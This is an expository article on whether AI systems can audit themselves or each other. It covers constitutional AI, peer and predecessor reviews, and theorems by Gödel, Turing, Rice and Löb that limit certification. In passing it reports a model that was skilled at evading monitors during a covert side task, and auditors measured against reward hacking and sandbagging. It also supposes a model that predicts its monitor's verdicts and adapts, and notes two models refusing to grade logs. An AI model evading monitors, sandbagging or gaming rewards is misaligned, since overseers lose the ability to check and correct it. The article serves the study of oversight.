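# Can AI Systems Audit Themselves or Each Other? The Formal Objections and the Replies

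## What it means for an AI system to audit itself or its peers

An audit of an AI system checks whether the system's behaviour meets a stated requirement, such as refusing dangerous requests or never reporting an unfinished task as finished. People used to do nearly all of this checking, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. A system checks its own behaviour in a self-audit and the behaviour of another system of the same class in a peer audit.

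The main reason to use AI systems for auditing is the volume of material. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) start from a hacking incident whose investigators had to use AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They think models will inevitably oversee other models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) already describes one language model checking another's output as a default tool of AI oversight.

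Researchers disagree about how much such audits can establish. Critics conclude from theorems about self-reference, which Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and other logicians proved from the 1930s onwards, that no system can fully verify itself or a peer. Defenders reply that those theorems concern guarantees covering all possible systems, and that narrower checks still give useful assurance.

### Three designs

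The best-known form of self-audit is constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles, the constitution. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) sets out the steps. The model answers a prompt, is asked to criticise its answer against one principle (for example, by looking for discrimination or legal problems), and then revises the answer. Developers train the model further on the revised answers. In the next stage, which *Living constitutions* (2026) also describes, developers use reinforcement learning, with feedback based on the constitution in place of human ratings. The Swiss AI Initiative used a similar approach for its model Apertus, with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values.

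The instructions for a self-audit can be very simple. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critique prompt contains a principle and the earlier answer, and the model must give a rationale and a short list of required changes. The model is then told to revise the answer using only that critique. Neither step includes an outside check on whether the critique was right, and sometimes it is wrong. *Reflect* (2026) reports this problem with Self-Refine, a method in which a model scores its own answers and uses the scores as feedback. At times the feedback followed principles the model had most likely absorbed in earlier training, such as general helpfulness, instead of the constitution it was given. Rewording the prompts raised performance again. This kind of self-audit produces a better answer or a retrained model, not a certificate.

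In a second design, one model judges another model's output or a log of that model's actions and reasoning. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), one model gives a verdict on a question and another audits the verdict for bias. Hall and Thompson gave models the logs of AI agents working on test tasks and compared the models' findings with labels from human reviewers.

Self-audit and peer audit are not always clearly distinct. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate copies of one model, Fable 5, reviewed the lead analyst's work without sharing any memory of it. The first review overturned the lead's central claim, that a control condition was clean, so a fresh copy can catch real mistakes. According to the study's record, however, such copies share prior assumptions and may overlook the same violations, so the researchers reran two of the main analyses through GLM-5.2,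 a model from a different family.

In the third design, an existing model audits a newer one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's published report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a review by an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to much of the company's internal discussion and asked it whether the draft chapter on alignment misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5's main criticisms were that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and that it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the text.

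The predecessor took a much larger part in the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model probed Mythos 5.1 in simulated situations. The investigator played the user, made up tool results and could rewind the conversation. Mythos 5 then scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions. It also shared the investigator's job with a variant of itself trained only to be helpful. In some evaluations, Mythos 5.1 was better than every other model tested at evading monitors while carrying out a covert side task, so Mythos 5 was auditing a system that may be better than itself at hiding things.

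### Two meanings of "same class"

Formal writers and experimenters both talk about auditors of the same class or kind, but they do not mean the same thing.

In the theorems, two systems belong to the same class if they can run the same range of programs (equal expressive power) or prove the same range of statements (equal proof power). Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, treats an advanced AI as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor can verify the full behaviour of a Turing-complete system, one that can run any program any computer can run, only if the supervisor can represent that behaviour, which requires it to be Turing-complete too. The argument does not depend on who trained the supervisor or on what data.

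In the experiments, "same class" means the same model family, a line of models from one developer that share much of their training. *Chain-of-Models* compared two auditors of a Qwen model, one from the Qwen family and the other OpenAI's GPT-4o. On factual questions with a misleading appeal to authority, the Qwen auditor raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o did better than the Qwen auditor on three of the four biases tested. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found that using auditors from different families lowered error correlation, the degree to which two auditors miss the same faults more often than chance predicts, but did not remove the blind spot.

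A Qwen model and a GPT model come from different families, but an argument that idealises both as Turing machines puts them in one class. The theorems therefore still apply when the auditor comes from a rival company. How often two Qwen models will make the same mistake is an empirical question. The theorems give no estimate of it, and evidence about it neither supports nor weakens them.

### Ten short programs

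A semantic property of a program concerns what the program does on its inputs, regardless of how the code is written. Never deleting a file is a semantic property, whereas having at most a hundred lines is a structural one, which anyone can check by counting. Gumbau Mezquita classifies safety as a semantic property because it concerns what a system does.

Suppose a checker has to report which of ten short programs never delete a file. Each program takes a whole number as input. A cautious checker reads each program's code and returns "safe" if it contains no delete command, "unsafe" if the first line deletes a file, and "don't know" otherwise. A lenient checker follows the same rules but returns "safe" instead of "don't know".

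| Programs | What they do | Cautious checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with no delete command | Never delete | safe | safe |
| One that deletes if the input's square is negative | Never deletes | don't know | safe |
| One that searches for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³ and deletes if it finds any | Never deletes | don't know | safe |
| One that deletes only on input 7919 | Deletes | don't know | safe |
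| Two that delete on the first line | Delete | unsafe | unsafe |

An auditor is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. The cautious checker is sound, since all five of its certificates are right. It is not complete, because two harmless programs go without one. The lenient checker is complete but unsound: it certifies all seven harmless programs and, with them, the one that deletes a file on input 7919. (Logicians also use "sound" of a theory, meaning that it proves only truths.)

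"Don't know" is an abstention. A checker that abstained on all ten programs would be sound but useless, so a claim of soundness means little unless we know how often the auditor abstains.

The cautious checker is sound because it looks for a structural fact, the absence of a delete command, that guarantees the semantic one. It never works out what a program would do, which can be very hard even for a few lines of code. To certify the program that searches for cubes, a checker would have to establish that no such numbers exist, which is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. A handwritten list of ten correct answers would be both sound and complete for these ten programs, but the theorems apply when the class contains every program anyone could write.

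### Four strengths of guarantee

The strongest form of audit would be a total certifier, a procedure that always halts with a correct yes or no for every system in the class. The theorems rule out this guarantee. In *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, Nova Spivack defines the target as a "total internal self-certifier", which a system would run on itself using only its own resources, and names constitutional AI among the proposals that rest on a hope of this sort. The computer-checked proof uses a diagonal argument, in which the certifier is given a question about its own answer.

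A sound verdict with abstentions is a weaker requirement. The auditor may decline to answer, but whatever it certifies does have the property. The theorems allow this, as the cautious checker shows, but the auditor is less useful the more often it abstains. It may abstain rarely on a small program designed to be checked. On a large language model, whose code is uniform arithmetic with no delete command to look for, a sound checker might abstain on nearly every question of interest.

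Some abstentions in current practice are of a different kind. Anthropic's judge model gives no score for a dimension that could not apply to a session. The missing score means that the question was irrelevant, not that the judge was unsure. Fable 5 and Opus 5, two of the models Hall and Thompson tried as auditors, refused to grade the logs at all.

The next kind of result is a verdict with a known error probability, meaning that the auditor is sometimes wrong but someone has measured how often. Hall and Thompson tested auditors set to flag 5% of clean logs by mistake. The strongest caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on the assigned task) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding one's true abilities). If 100 logs out of 10,000 contained sandbagging, an auditor with those error rates would flag 80 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 clean logs, so only about one flag in seven would be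 genuine. The rates also come from logs that humans had already labelled. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* points out that such labels are missing in deployment, where oversight matters most. An error rate measured on one set of logs also may not hold for another.

The weakest guarantee is a pass rate, the share of sampled cases in which the system behaved acceptably. A pass rate can support an error probability if the trials are independent and drawn at random from real use. If n such trials produce no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, or roughly one in 1,400 for 4,100 trials. Anthropic's sessions do not meet this condition because they start from a largely handwritten list of scenarios. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, and it lists very long tasks, groups of agents and languages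 other than English among the possible blind spots. It also reports that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents.

Rare failures are the hardest to catch by sampling. A tester who tried the inputs from 0 to 1,000 on the program that deletes at 7919 would find no failure. Gumbau Mezquita generalises this by constructing, for every finite set of tests of this form, a machine that passes them all and fails on the next input. Anthropic accepts a similar limit in practice, and says that no feasible number of investigations could characterise the rarest behaviours well.

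Much of the dispute about AI auditing depends on which of these four guarantees a person demands. A developer who wants to know whether this year's model behaves better than last year's can make do with a pass rate. A critic who wants a certificate covering every input and every future version of the system is asking for something close to a total certifier. The two can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AI can audit AI.

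### The main positions

Gumbau Mezquita holds that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive artificial general intelligence infallibly, completely and within a practical amount of computing time. Adding supervisors of equal power reproduces the gap at every level, and a weaker supervisor will have blind spots that can cause it to miss violations. Lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

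Spivack's claim about self-audit is that no sufficiently expressive system can have a total internal procedure that correctly certifies nontrivial properties of its own behaviour (those neither always true nor always false), and that greater capability does not remove this limit. External evaluators with different coverage can still expand what gets certified, and bounded properties can still be verified.

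Other writers look for restrictions that would make guarantees possible. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues (2025) would limit AI to finite machines that are certain to halt, which a checker could in principle examine exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita also reports that Agarwal (2026) works with samples and asks what guarantees statistics can support.

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for weaker or comparable systems to oversee stronger ones, for example by having AI systems debate each other. Hall and Thompson want a science that measures how well models do this work. They consider today's AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Anthropic calls the reviews by Mythos 5 an "experimental source of additional assurance" and uses them alongside expert reading of transcripts and tests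 by outside partners.

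## Why no program can certify every fact about its own behaviour

One program on which any proposed certifier fails is enough to show that no total certifier exists. The program is three lines long, and most formal objections to self-audit start from it.

### A program that does the opposite

Take again the property of never deleting a file, and suppose someone offers a certifier for it. The following program, which ignores its input, defeats the certifier:

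1. Run the certifier on the text of this program.
2. If the answer is "safe", delete a file.
3. Otherwise, stop.

As long as the certifier does not delete files while it runs, four things can happen.

| What the certifier does | What the program then does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Returns "safe" | Deletes a file | A false certificate |
| Returns "unsafe" | Stops | A false alarm |
| Returns "don't know" | Stops | A harmless program without a certificate |
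| Never answers | Waits for ever | A harmless program without a certificate |

A total certifier must return "safe" or "unsafe" for every program. Either answer is wrong for a program that runs the certifier on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. A certifier that abstains or never answers makes no mistake about this program, but it is incomplete.

The two checkers for the ten short programs fail in different ways. Each needs its own version of the program, since line 1 must run that checker. The cautious checker returns "don't know" because its version contains a delete command, so a harmless program goes without a certificate. The lenient checker returns "safe" because its version does not delete a file on line 1, and the program then deletes a file.

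Line 1 does not require the program to contain a complete copy of itself, because the program can be built from a helper. The helper takes any program text p as input, writes the text of the program "run p on p", runs the certifier on that text and then does the opposite of the verdict. When the helper runs on its own text, the certifier receives the text "run the helper on the helper", which describes the computation under way.

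### The halting problem

The best-known use of this trick concerns halting, which means whether a program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a procedure H always answered this question correctly. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) describes a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to find out whether p halts on its own text. If p halts, q loops for ever, and if p does not halt, q halts. When q runs on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

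Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be pictured as a grid with every program listed down the side and every program's text listed along the top as an input. The diagonal cells show what each program does when given its own text, and q differs from every program in the grid on that program's text.

Writers commonly credit the theorem to Turing (1936), but *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* addresses a slightly different question, which is whether a machine that prints digits will keep printing them forever or get stuck. Turing assumed that some machine could answer this question, used it to build a second machine, and showed that neither answer could be right for the second machine. *An impossible program* (Strachey, 1965), published in *The Computer Journal*, gives a short version of the proof in program code. Turing had once explained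 a proof to Strachey, who had since forgotten the details.

If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this, but no amount of running can show that a program will never halt. Likewise, testing can show that a program deletes files, but not that it never will. A tester can try more and more inputs for more and more steps, switching between runs so that an endless one does not block the rest, and will eventually find any deletion the program would make.

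No procedure can eventually certify every harmless program without ever certifying a harmful one. If such a procedure existed, we could run it alongside the search for deletions. One of the two would always finish, so together they would make a total certifier. A sound auditor therefore cannot be complete, even with unlimited time.

### Rice's theorem

The same limit applies to properties other than halting and deleting files. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm correctly decides for every program whether it has that property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so that two programs with the same results on the same inputs both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

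The proof is a reduction: it turns a decider for P into a decider for halting, which cannot exist.

1. Consider a program that never halts on any input, and assume that it lacks P. If it has P, work with the opposite property instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.
2. Choose some program b that has P.
3. To find out whether a program a halts on input i, write a new program t. On any input j, t first runs a on i and discards the result, and then runs b on j and returns what b returns.
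4. If a halts on i, t computes exactly what b computes, so t has P. If a does not halt on i, t never reaches its second stage. It then behaves like the program that never halts, so it lacks P.
5. Give the text of t to the decider for P. Its answer shows whether a halts on i.

Keller (2006) points out in *Notes on Effective Computability* that the proof needs the assumption in its first step. Without it, t might have P in both cases, and we could learn nothing about a from the decider's answer.

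For file deletion, program t simulates program a on input i and then deletes a file. The simulation keeps a's own delete commands from having any real effect, so t deletes a file only if a halts on i. Certifying that t never deletes a file would therefore certify that a never halts on i. Rice's theorem applies to deletion only if deletions count as part of what a program computes, but this argument works without that convention.

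### From all programs to one system

Rice's theorem concerns a certifier for all programs, whereas a self-audit concerns one system. The two are connected because a general-purpose machine can run any program. Keller describes a universal machine, which takes the text of a machine M and an input x and does whatever M would do on x. The universal machine therefore halts on that pair exactly when M halts on x. No algorithm can decide whether M halts on x for every pair, so no algorithm, including one that the universal machine runs itself, can predict for every input whether the universal machine will halt.

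An AI agent that runs code for its users is in a similar position, if we ignore limits on memory and time. To certify how it would behave on every possible request, it would have to know what every possible script does.

Spivack's theorem states this limit for self-audit. *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* applies it to "diagonal-capable" systems, which can represent their own computations and encode questions about themselves, and counts all capable AI systems among them. The article's informal proof never uses the property under audit. A cleaner proof uses it as follows. Let S be a total certifier for a nontrivial semantic property, let g be a program that has the property, and let b be one that lacks it. Let d be a program that runs S on d's own text, then behaves like b if S returns "yes" and like g if S returns "no". S is wrong about d in either case, because d lacks the property if S returns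 "yes" and has it if S returns "no".

This proof assumes that the system can build d from any certifier it can run, and that programs can refer to their own text. Reflexive Reality's *Research Abstracts*, which summarise the papers behind Spivack's article, list two premises that appear to match these assumptions, "anti-decider closure" and a "fixed-point premise". According to the abstracts, total internal verifiers can exist without the second premise, at least for limited classes of claims. For ordinary computable procedures, the result is in effect Rice's theorem.

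Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified Spivack's proof, so the conclusion follows from the premises. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) describe an earlier computer check of the halting theorem, for which they gave their program some definitions and intermediate steps.

Spivack extends the theorem to self-improvement and concludes that no internal procedure can correctly judge every change a system might make to itself. The theorem does not support the article's further conclusion that a system's report of its own alignment is not evidence of alignment. It rules out a certifier that is right in every case, but a report that is usually right would still be evidence. Nor does the theorem support the claim that the barrier becomes tighter as systems become more capable, because it applies equally to an old home computer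 with unlimited memory and to the largest AI model.

The article also says that the theorem does not constrain external verification. This is correct for the theorem as stated, but Rice's theorem applies to any algorithm, including one that runs outside the system it audits. An external auditor that is itself a program cannot be a total certifier either, so computability alone gives no reason to prefer it to a self-audit.

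### An auditor that may abstain

An auditor that sometimes answers "don't know" can avoid every error. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that such an auditor must still miss some cases that people can settle with a short proof. The paper proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, a result that depends on how it defines those three terms.

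A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. For an auditor, this means that neither its "yes" nor its "no" is ever wrong. People trust a system if they assume it is accurate, whether because of a proof or tests. Since this assumption can be mistaken or missing, a system can be trusted or accurate without being both. A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution, so one such problem that it can never solve is enough to disqualify it.

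The first property to consider is halting on every input, and a program that does this is called well-behaved. In the simplest version of the proof, the auditor A always halts and uses no randomness. A program runs A on its own text, loops for ever if A returns "well-behaved", and otherwise returns 0. If A is accurate, it cannot return "well-behaved", because the program would then loop for ever. The program therefore returns 0 on every input, which makes it well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can reach this conclusion, but A can never certify the program.

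The full proof also covers auditors that sometimes run for ever. Running such an auditor might take for ever, so the new program checks a trace instead, a written record of every step the auditor took. Checking a finite record always comes to an end. The program, here called G, takes a program P and a trace T as its input:

1. If T is not a valid trace of A working on P, return 0.
2. If T ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved, run P on the pair (P, T) and return "Not" followed by whatever P returns.
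3. In every other case, return 0.

The first lemma is that if A is accurate, G halts on every input. Only running P might go on for ever, and G runs P only if A has classified P as well-behaved. Since A is accurate, P halts, and so does G.

According to the second lemma, A never returns "well-behaved" for G. If it did, the run would have a valid trace T ending with "well-behaved". Given the pair (G, T), G would then have to return "Not" followed by its own output on that pair, which is impossible because no finite output is equal to itself with an extra word in front.

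Panigrahy and Sharan state the second lemma for any A, but the proof works only if A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, G could call itself forever without returning anything, and there would be no contradiction. The theorem still holds because it concerns only accurate systems.

The lemmas show that G is well-behaved and that an accurate A cannot certify it, although people who trust A can prove that G is well-behaved. This remains true if A uses randomness. If A had any chance of certifying G, some valid trace would end with that verdict, which leads to the same contradiction.

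A similar construction works for any nontrivial semantic property, including never entering a harmful state. It assumes that A always halts and that running A does not by itself determine whether a program has the property. If A itself entered a harmful state, for instance, every program that ran A would enter one too.

### What people know that the auditor cannot use

People can prove that G is well-behaved only by assuming that A is accurate. If A used the same argument to return "well-behaved" for G, G would call itself forever on one of its inputs. The verdict would then be false, and so would the assumption that A is accurate. This difficulty is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem.

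The theorem therefore applies directly to self-audit. G is guaranteed to halt only because A's verdicts are correct, so A would be relying on its own accuracy if it certified G.

The argument resembles an older one about human minds. The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued from Gödel's theorems that people have mathematical insights no machine can have, because people can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove. A main objection is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from the Lucas–Penrose argument. They claim only that people who trust an accurate system can solve a problem that the system cannot, not that people can outdo every AI system.

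The advantage in their proof does not seem to depend on being human. Another program that took A's accuracy as a premise could give the same short proof. The prover has the advantage because it is outside A and can assume that A is accurate, which A cannot safely assume about itself. The other program would have its own version of G that it could not certify.

### Time limits and probabilities

A time limit makes the problem solvable in principle, since anyone can find out whether a program halts within T steps by running it for T steps. The remaining difficulty is how long this takes. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for any accurate, deterministic system A and any limit T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" about it unless A runs for almost T steps. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program does not halt within T steps,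 however large T is.

The program runs A on itself and stops as soon as A returns "does not halt within the limit". If A returned this verdict early, the program would stop within the limit and make the verdict false. With a limit of a trillion steps, A would therefore need almost a trillion steps to reach a conclusion that the short proof gives at once. The same restriction applies to checking whether one point in a finite network can be reached from another, because the successive states of a program form such a network.

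They also relax the demand for accuracy. They call A calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program's real probability of halting is within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt". They then describe a program that runs A on the program's own text many times and compares how often A outputs "halts" with the tosses of a fair coin. The program loops forever if "halts" seems to come up more than half the time, and halts otherwise.

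If A outputs "halts" 80% of the time, the program halts at most 1% of the time, so A is badly calibrated. If A outputs "halts" 30% of the time, the program halts at least 99% of the time, although calibration allows at most 55%. At exactly 50%, the comparison rarely finishes, and the program halts at most 10% of the time. To stay calibrated, A must never output "halts", but then the program halts at least 99% of the time.

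Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain on this program, which is slightly more than their proof establishes. A could output "does not halt" about a quarter of the time and still satisfy the definition, though it would never give the right answer.

Their definition is also stricter than usual. Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan require A's probabilities to be roughly right for every program. The theorem does not rule out an auditor with a known average error rate, like those Hall and Thompson tested, because such an auditor could be wrong about this one program and keep almost the same average.

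### How far the theorems reach

For any one fixed system, a trivial program gives the correct verdict, since either "print safe" or "print unsafe" is right. Keller explains that unsolvability concerns whether a single algorithm can answer for every machine, not whether a question about a specific machine can be answered. Defenders of AI auditing build on this point when they reply that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs.

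The difficulty is knowing which of the two verdicts is right. The program that searches for cubes was always harmless, so a checker that printed "safe" for it in 1600 would have been correct, but nobody at the time could have known that.

The halting theorem does limit what people can prove about individual programs. If a sound theory with computer-checkable proofs could prove that every program that never halts never halts, one could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never does. Either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. The halting theorem rules out such a procedure, so for any such theory, at least one program never halts but the theory cannot prove it. A stronger theory might prove that case, but there would be others it could not prove.

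Such cases may be rare in practice. A sound auditor must miss infinitely many harmless programs, because if it missed only finitely many, a developer could cover them all with a list. But they may still be a tiny share of the programs anyone would want to audit. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The missed programs in these proofs are also artificial, because each is built around the auditor that will judge it. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that programs that call an AI system in this way may become plausible as AI systems become more general. An AI model that predicts what its monitor will flag and changes its behaviour accordingly somewhat resembles the three-line program, and Anthropic already tests for the ability to evade monitors. But such a model can guess wrong, whereas the program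 in the proof runs the auditor and sees the actual verdict.

Panigrahy and Sharan argue that if a developer teaches the auditor the case it missed, the improved auditor will miss a new one. The cautious checker shows how this happens. Suppose we add a rule that the checker must return "safe" for the exact text of the three-line program. This is correct, because that program runs the old checker and then stops. If we then change line 1 to run the improved checker, the text is different and the new rule does not apply. The improved checker returns "don't know", and the program stops without deleting anything, so the checker has failed to certify another harmless program.

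## Why a reasoner cannot prove an equally strong reasoner sound

An auditor can support its verdicts with proofs, but those proofs are only as reliable as the auditor's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of inference. If the theory proves falsehoods, the auditor may certify a harmful system. A proof that the theory is sound would therefore be valuable, ideally one from the auditor or a peer of equal proof power. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that neither can supply one if the theory is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic.

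### Gödel's second theorem

The usual example of such a theory is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which consists of basic rules for whole numbers together with the principle of induction. Formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers, so a theory T that contains enough arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Logicians use the following notation:

- T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ.
- □φ is a statement in T's own language, meaning that some number codes a proof of φ in T.
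- φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ", and φ ↔ ψ means that each implies the other.
- Con(T) is short for "not □(0 = 1)", meaning that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Since a contradiction lets a theory prove everything, Con(T) expresses the consistency of T.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory T that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can recognise. No such T proves Con(T). Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, lists the three facts about □ on which the usual proof relies:

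1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ, because T can check any actual proof.
2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside T.

Even if T could prove Con(T), the proof would be poor evidence that T is consistent. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. It says Gödel's theorem is important because it limits what theories can prove about other theories. If T cannot prove Con(T), no weaker theory can either, and this ended David Hilbert's hope of justifying all of mathematics from a small, uncontroversial part of it.

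Consistency is also a much weaker property than soundness. A 2016 post on Oxford University Press's blog gives the example of adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. The new theory is consistent, because PA cannot refute the added axiom, but it proves a false statement. An auditor that relied on this theory could reach false conclusions even though it would never contradict itself.

### Löb's theorem

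We would like an auditor's theory T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a given φ only if it already proves φ.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a derivation that starts with a self-referential sentence. A diagonal argument, like the one behind the three-line program, yields a sentence ψ for which T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Roughly, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The proof then goes as follows:

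1. Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ.
2. T ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), because a proof of ψ gives a proof of its equivalent.
3. T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by the second fact about □.
4. T ⊢ □ψ → □φ, because the third fact supplies □□ψ.
5. T ⊢ □ψ → φ, from lines 4 and 1.
6. T ⊢ ψ, because ψ is equivalent to the statement proved in line 5.
7. T ⊢ □ψ, by the first fact.
8. T ⊢ φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's second theorem follows if we let φ be 0 = 1. Con(T) is then the same as □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so a theory that proved Con(T) would also prove 0 = 1.

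Ahrenbach shows that the same derivation works if □ stands for belief. It requires an agent that can form self-referential sentences, believes what follows from its beliefs, believes every theorem of its logic, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. KD45, a widely used logic of belief, includes the theorem that the agent's beliefs are consistent. The agent therefore believes this theorem, and by Löb's theorem it also believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms to avoid the problem.

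### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied Löb's theorem to an AI agent that builds its own successor. Agents "tile" if each approves a successor much like itself, so that the design repeats like tiles.

Researchers looked for proofs instead of tests because small risks add up over many self-modifications. If each change carried an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, a system that changed itself 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A change that is proved safe adds no such risk if the axioms are true.

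Suppose agent A takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. A considers building agent B, which will follow the same rule and use the same theory. Before building B, A must prove that whatever B does will be safe.

1. A can study B's design and prove that B takes an action a only if □Safe(a), that is, only if T proves that a is safe.
2. A needs to conclude Safe(a).
3. For that, A needs T to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a that B might take.
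4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe.

If T proved the implication for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. If A used the broader principle that whatever T proves is true, T would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then be inconsistent and prove everything.

A can still approve any action it has already proved safe. But this defeats the purpose of building B, which is to find actions and proofs that A has not found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle" is that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

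One reply, from *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, is that any agent that relies on a logic must already believe, outside that logic, that the logic is sound. This belief extends to other agents' proofs, so A can accept B's proofs as well as its own.

The reply explains why A can reasonably act on a proof it receives from B. But A must decide whether to build B before B produces any proofs. If A uses its outside belief as a premise in this decision, it reasons in a stronger theory than T. It can then approve a successor that uses T, but it faces the same obstacle with a successor that uses the stronger theory.

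Another objection is that the model may have little to do with real AI. One commenter on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper thought there were so many possible models of a self-improving system that work on any one of them was unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky had already conceded, when announcing the paper, that it was far from describing a realistic AI, but argued that someone who could not say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a practical chess program. In the later discussion, Yudkowsky added that the point was to get started, because even a formalism that does not fit realistic agents lets researchers state what they cannot yet do.

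The obstacle applies to a proposed improvement on current audits, in which a system would accept a change to itself only with a proof that all its later behaviour would be safe. It does not show that the audits language models now perform on one another fail, because those models do not rely only on proofs in a fixed theory.

### Why peers cannot certify each other

Two auditors with different theories might do better than A and B, which used the same one. But if the two theories, T₁ and T₂, prove the same arithmetical statements, neither can certify the other. If T₁ proved Con(T₂), T₂ would prove it too, which would contradict Gödel's theorem.

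If the theories prove different statements, one may be able to certify the other, but they cannot certify each other. Suppose T₁ and T₂ both contain enough arithmetic, and that T₁ ⊢ Con(T₂) and T₂ ⊢ Con(T₁). Write □₂ for "provable in T₂".

1. T₂ has an actual proof of Con(T₁), which T₁ can check. So T₁ ⊢ □₂Con(T₁).
2. If T₁ were inconsistent, there would be a finite proof of 0 = 1 in T₁, which T₂ could check. T₁ can prove this general fact, so T₁ ⊢ not-Con(T₁) → □₂(not-Con(T₁)).
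3. T₂ would then prove both Con(T₁) and its opposite. So T₁ ⊢ not-Con(T₁) → not-Con(T₂).
4. But T₁ ⊢ Con(T₂), so T₁ ⊢ Con(T₁).

T₁ is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. The same argument with the theories swapped shows that T₂ is inconsistent too. So if two auditors each proved the other consistent, both would be inconsistent.

A ring of auditors fails for the same reason. Suppose T₁ proves Con(T₂) and T₂ proves Con(T₃). If T₃ were inconsistent, T₂ could verify a derivation of the contradiction and so prove not-Con(T₃). Since T₂ also proves Con(T₃), it would be inconsistent too. T₁ can formalize this argument, and because it proves Con(T₂), it also proves Con(T₃). The same argument extends to longer chains, so if each theory proves the next one consistent and the last proves Con(T₁), then T₁ proves Con(T₁).

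So every finite group of consistent theories contains at least one that no member can prove consistent. Someone has to take that theory on trust or certify it from outside the group, which leads to the regress of supervisors that Gumbau Mezquita describes.

A theory that proves another consistent need not be stronger in every respect. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that a system neither weaker nor stronger than PA might prove Con(PA). Such a system could combine a weak theory of arithmetic with one extra axiom that PA cannot prove. People would then have to judge whether to accept that axiom. Similarly, people who verify proof checkers sometimes assume more than the checker does.

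### Passing on a weaker theory

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker theory. Let PA be level 0. Level 1 adds, for every φ, the axiom that if level 0 proves φ, then φ is true, and level 2 does the same for level 1. An agent at level 100 can approve a successor at level 99, because the agent's axioms include the statement that level 99 proves only truths.

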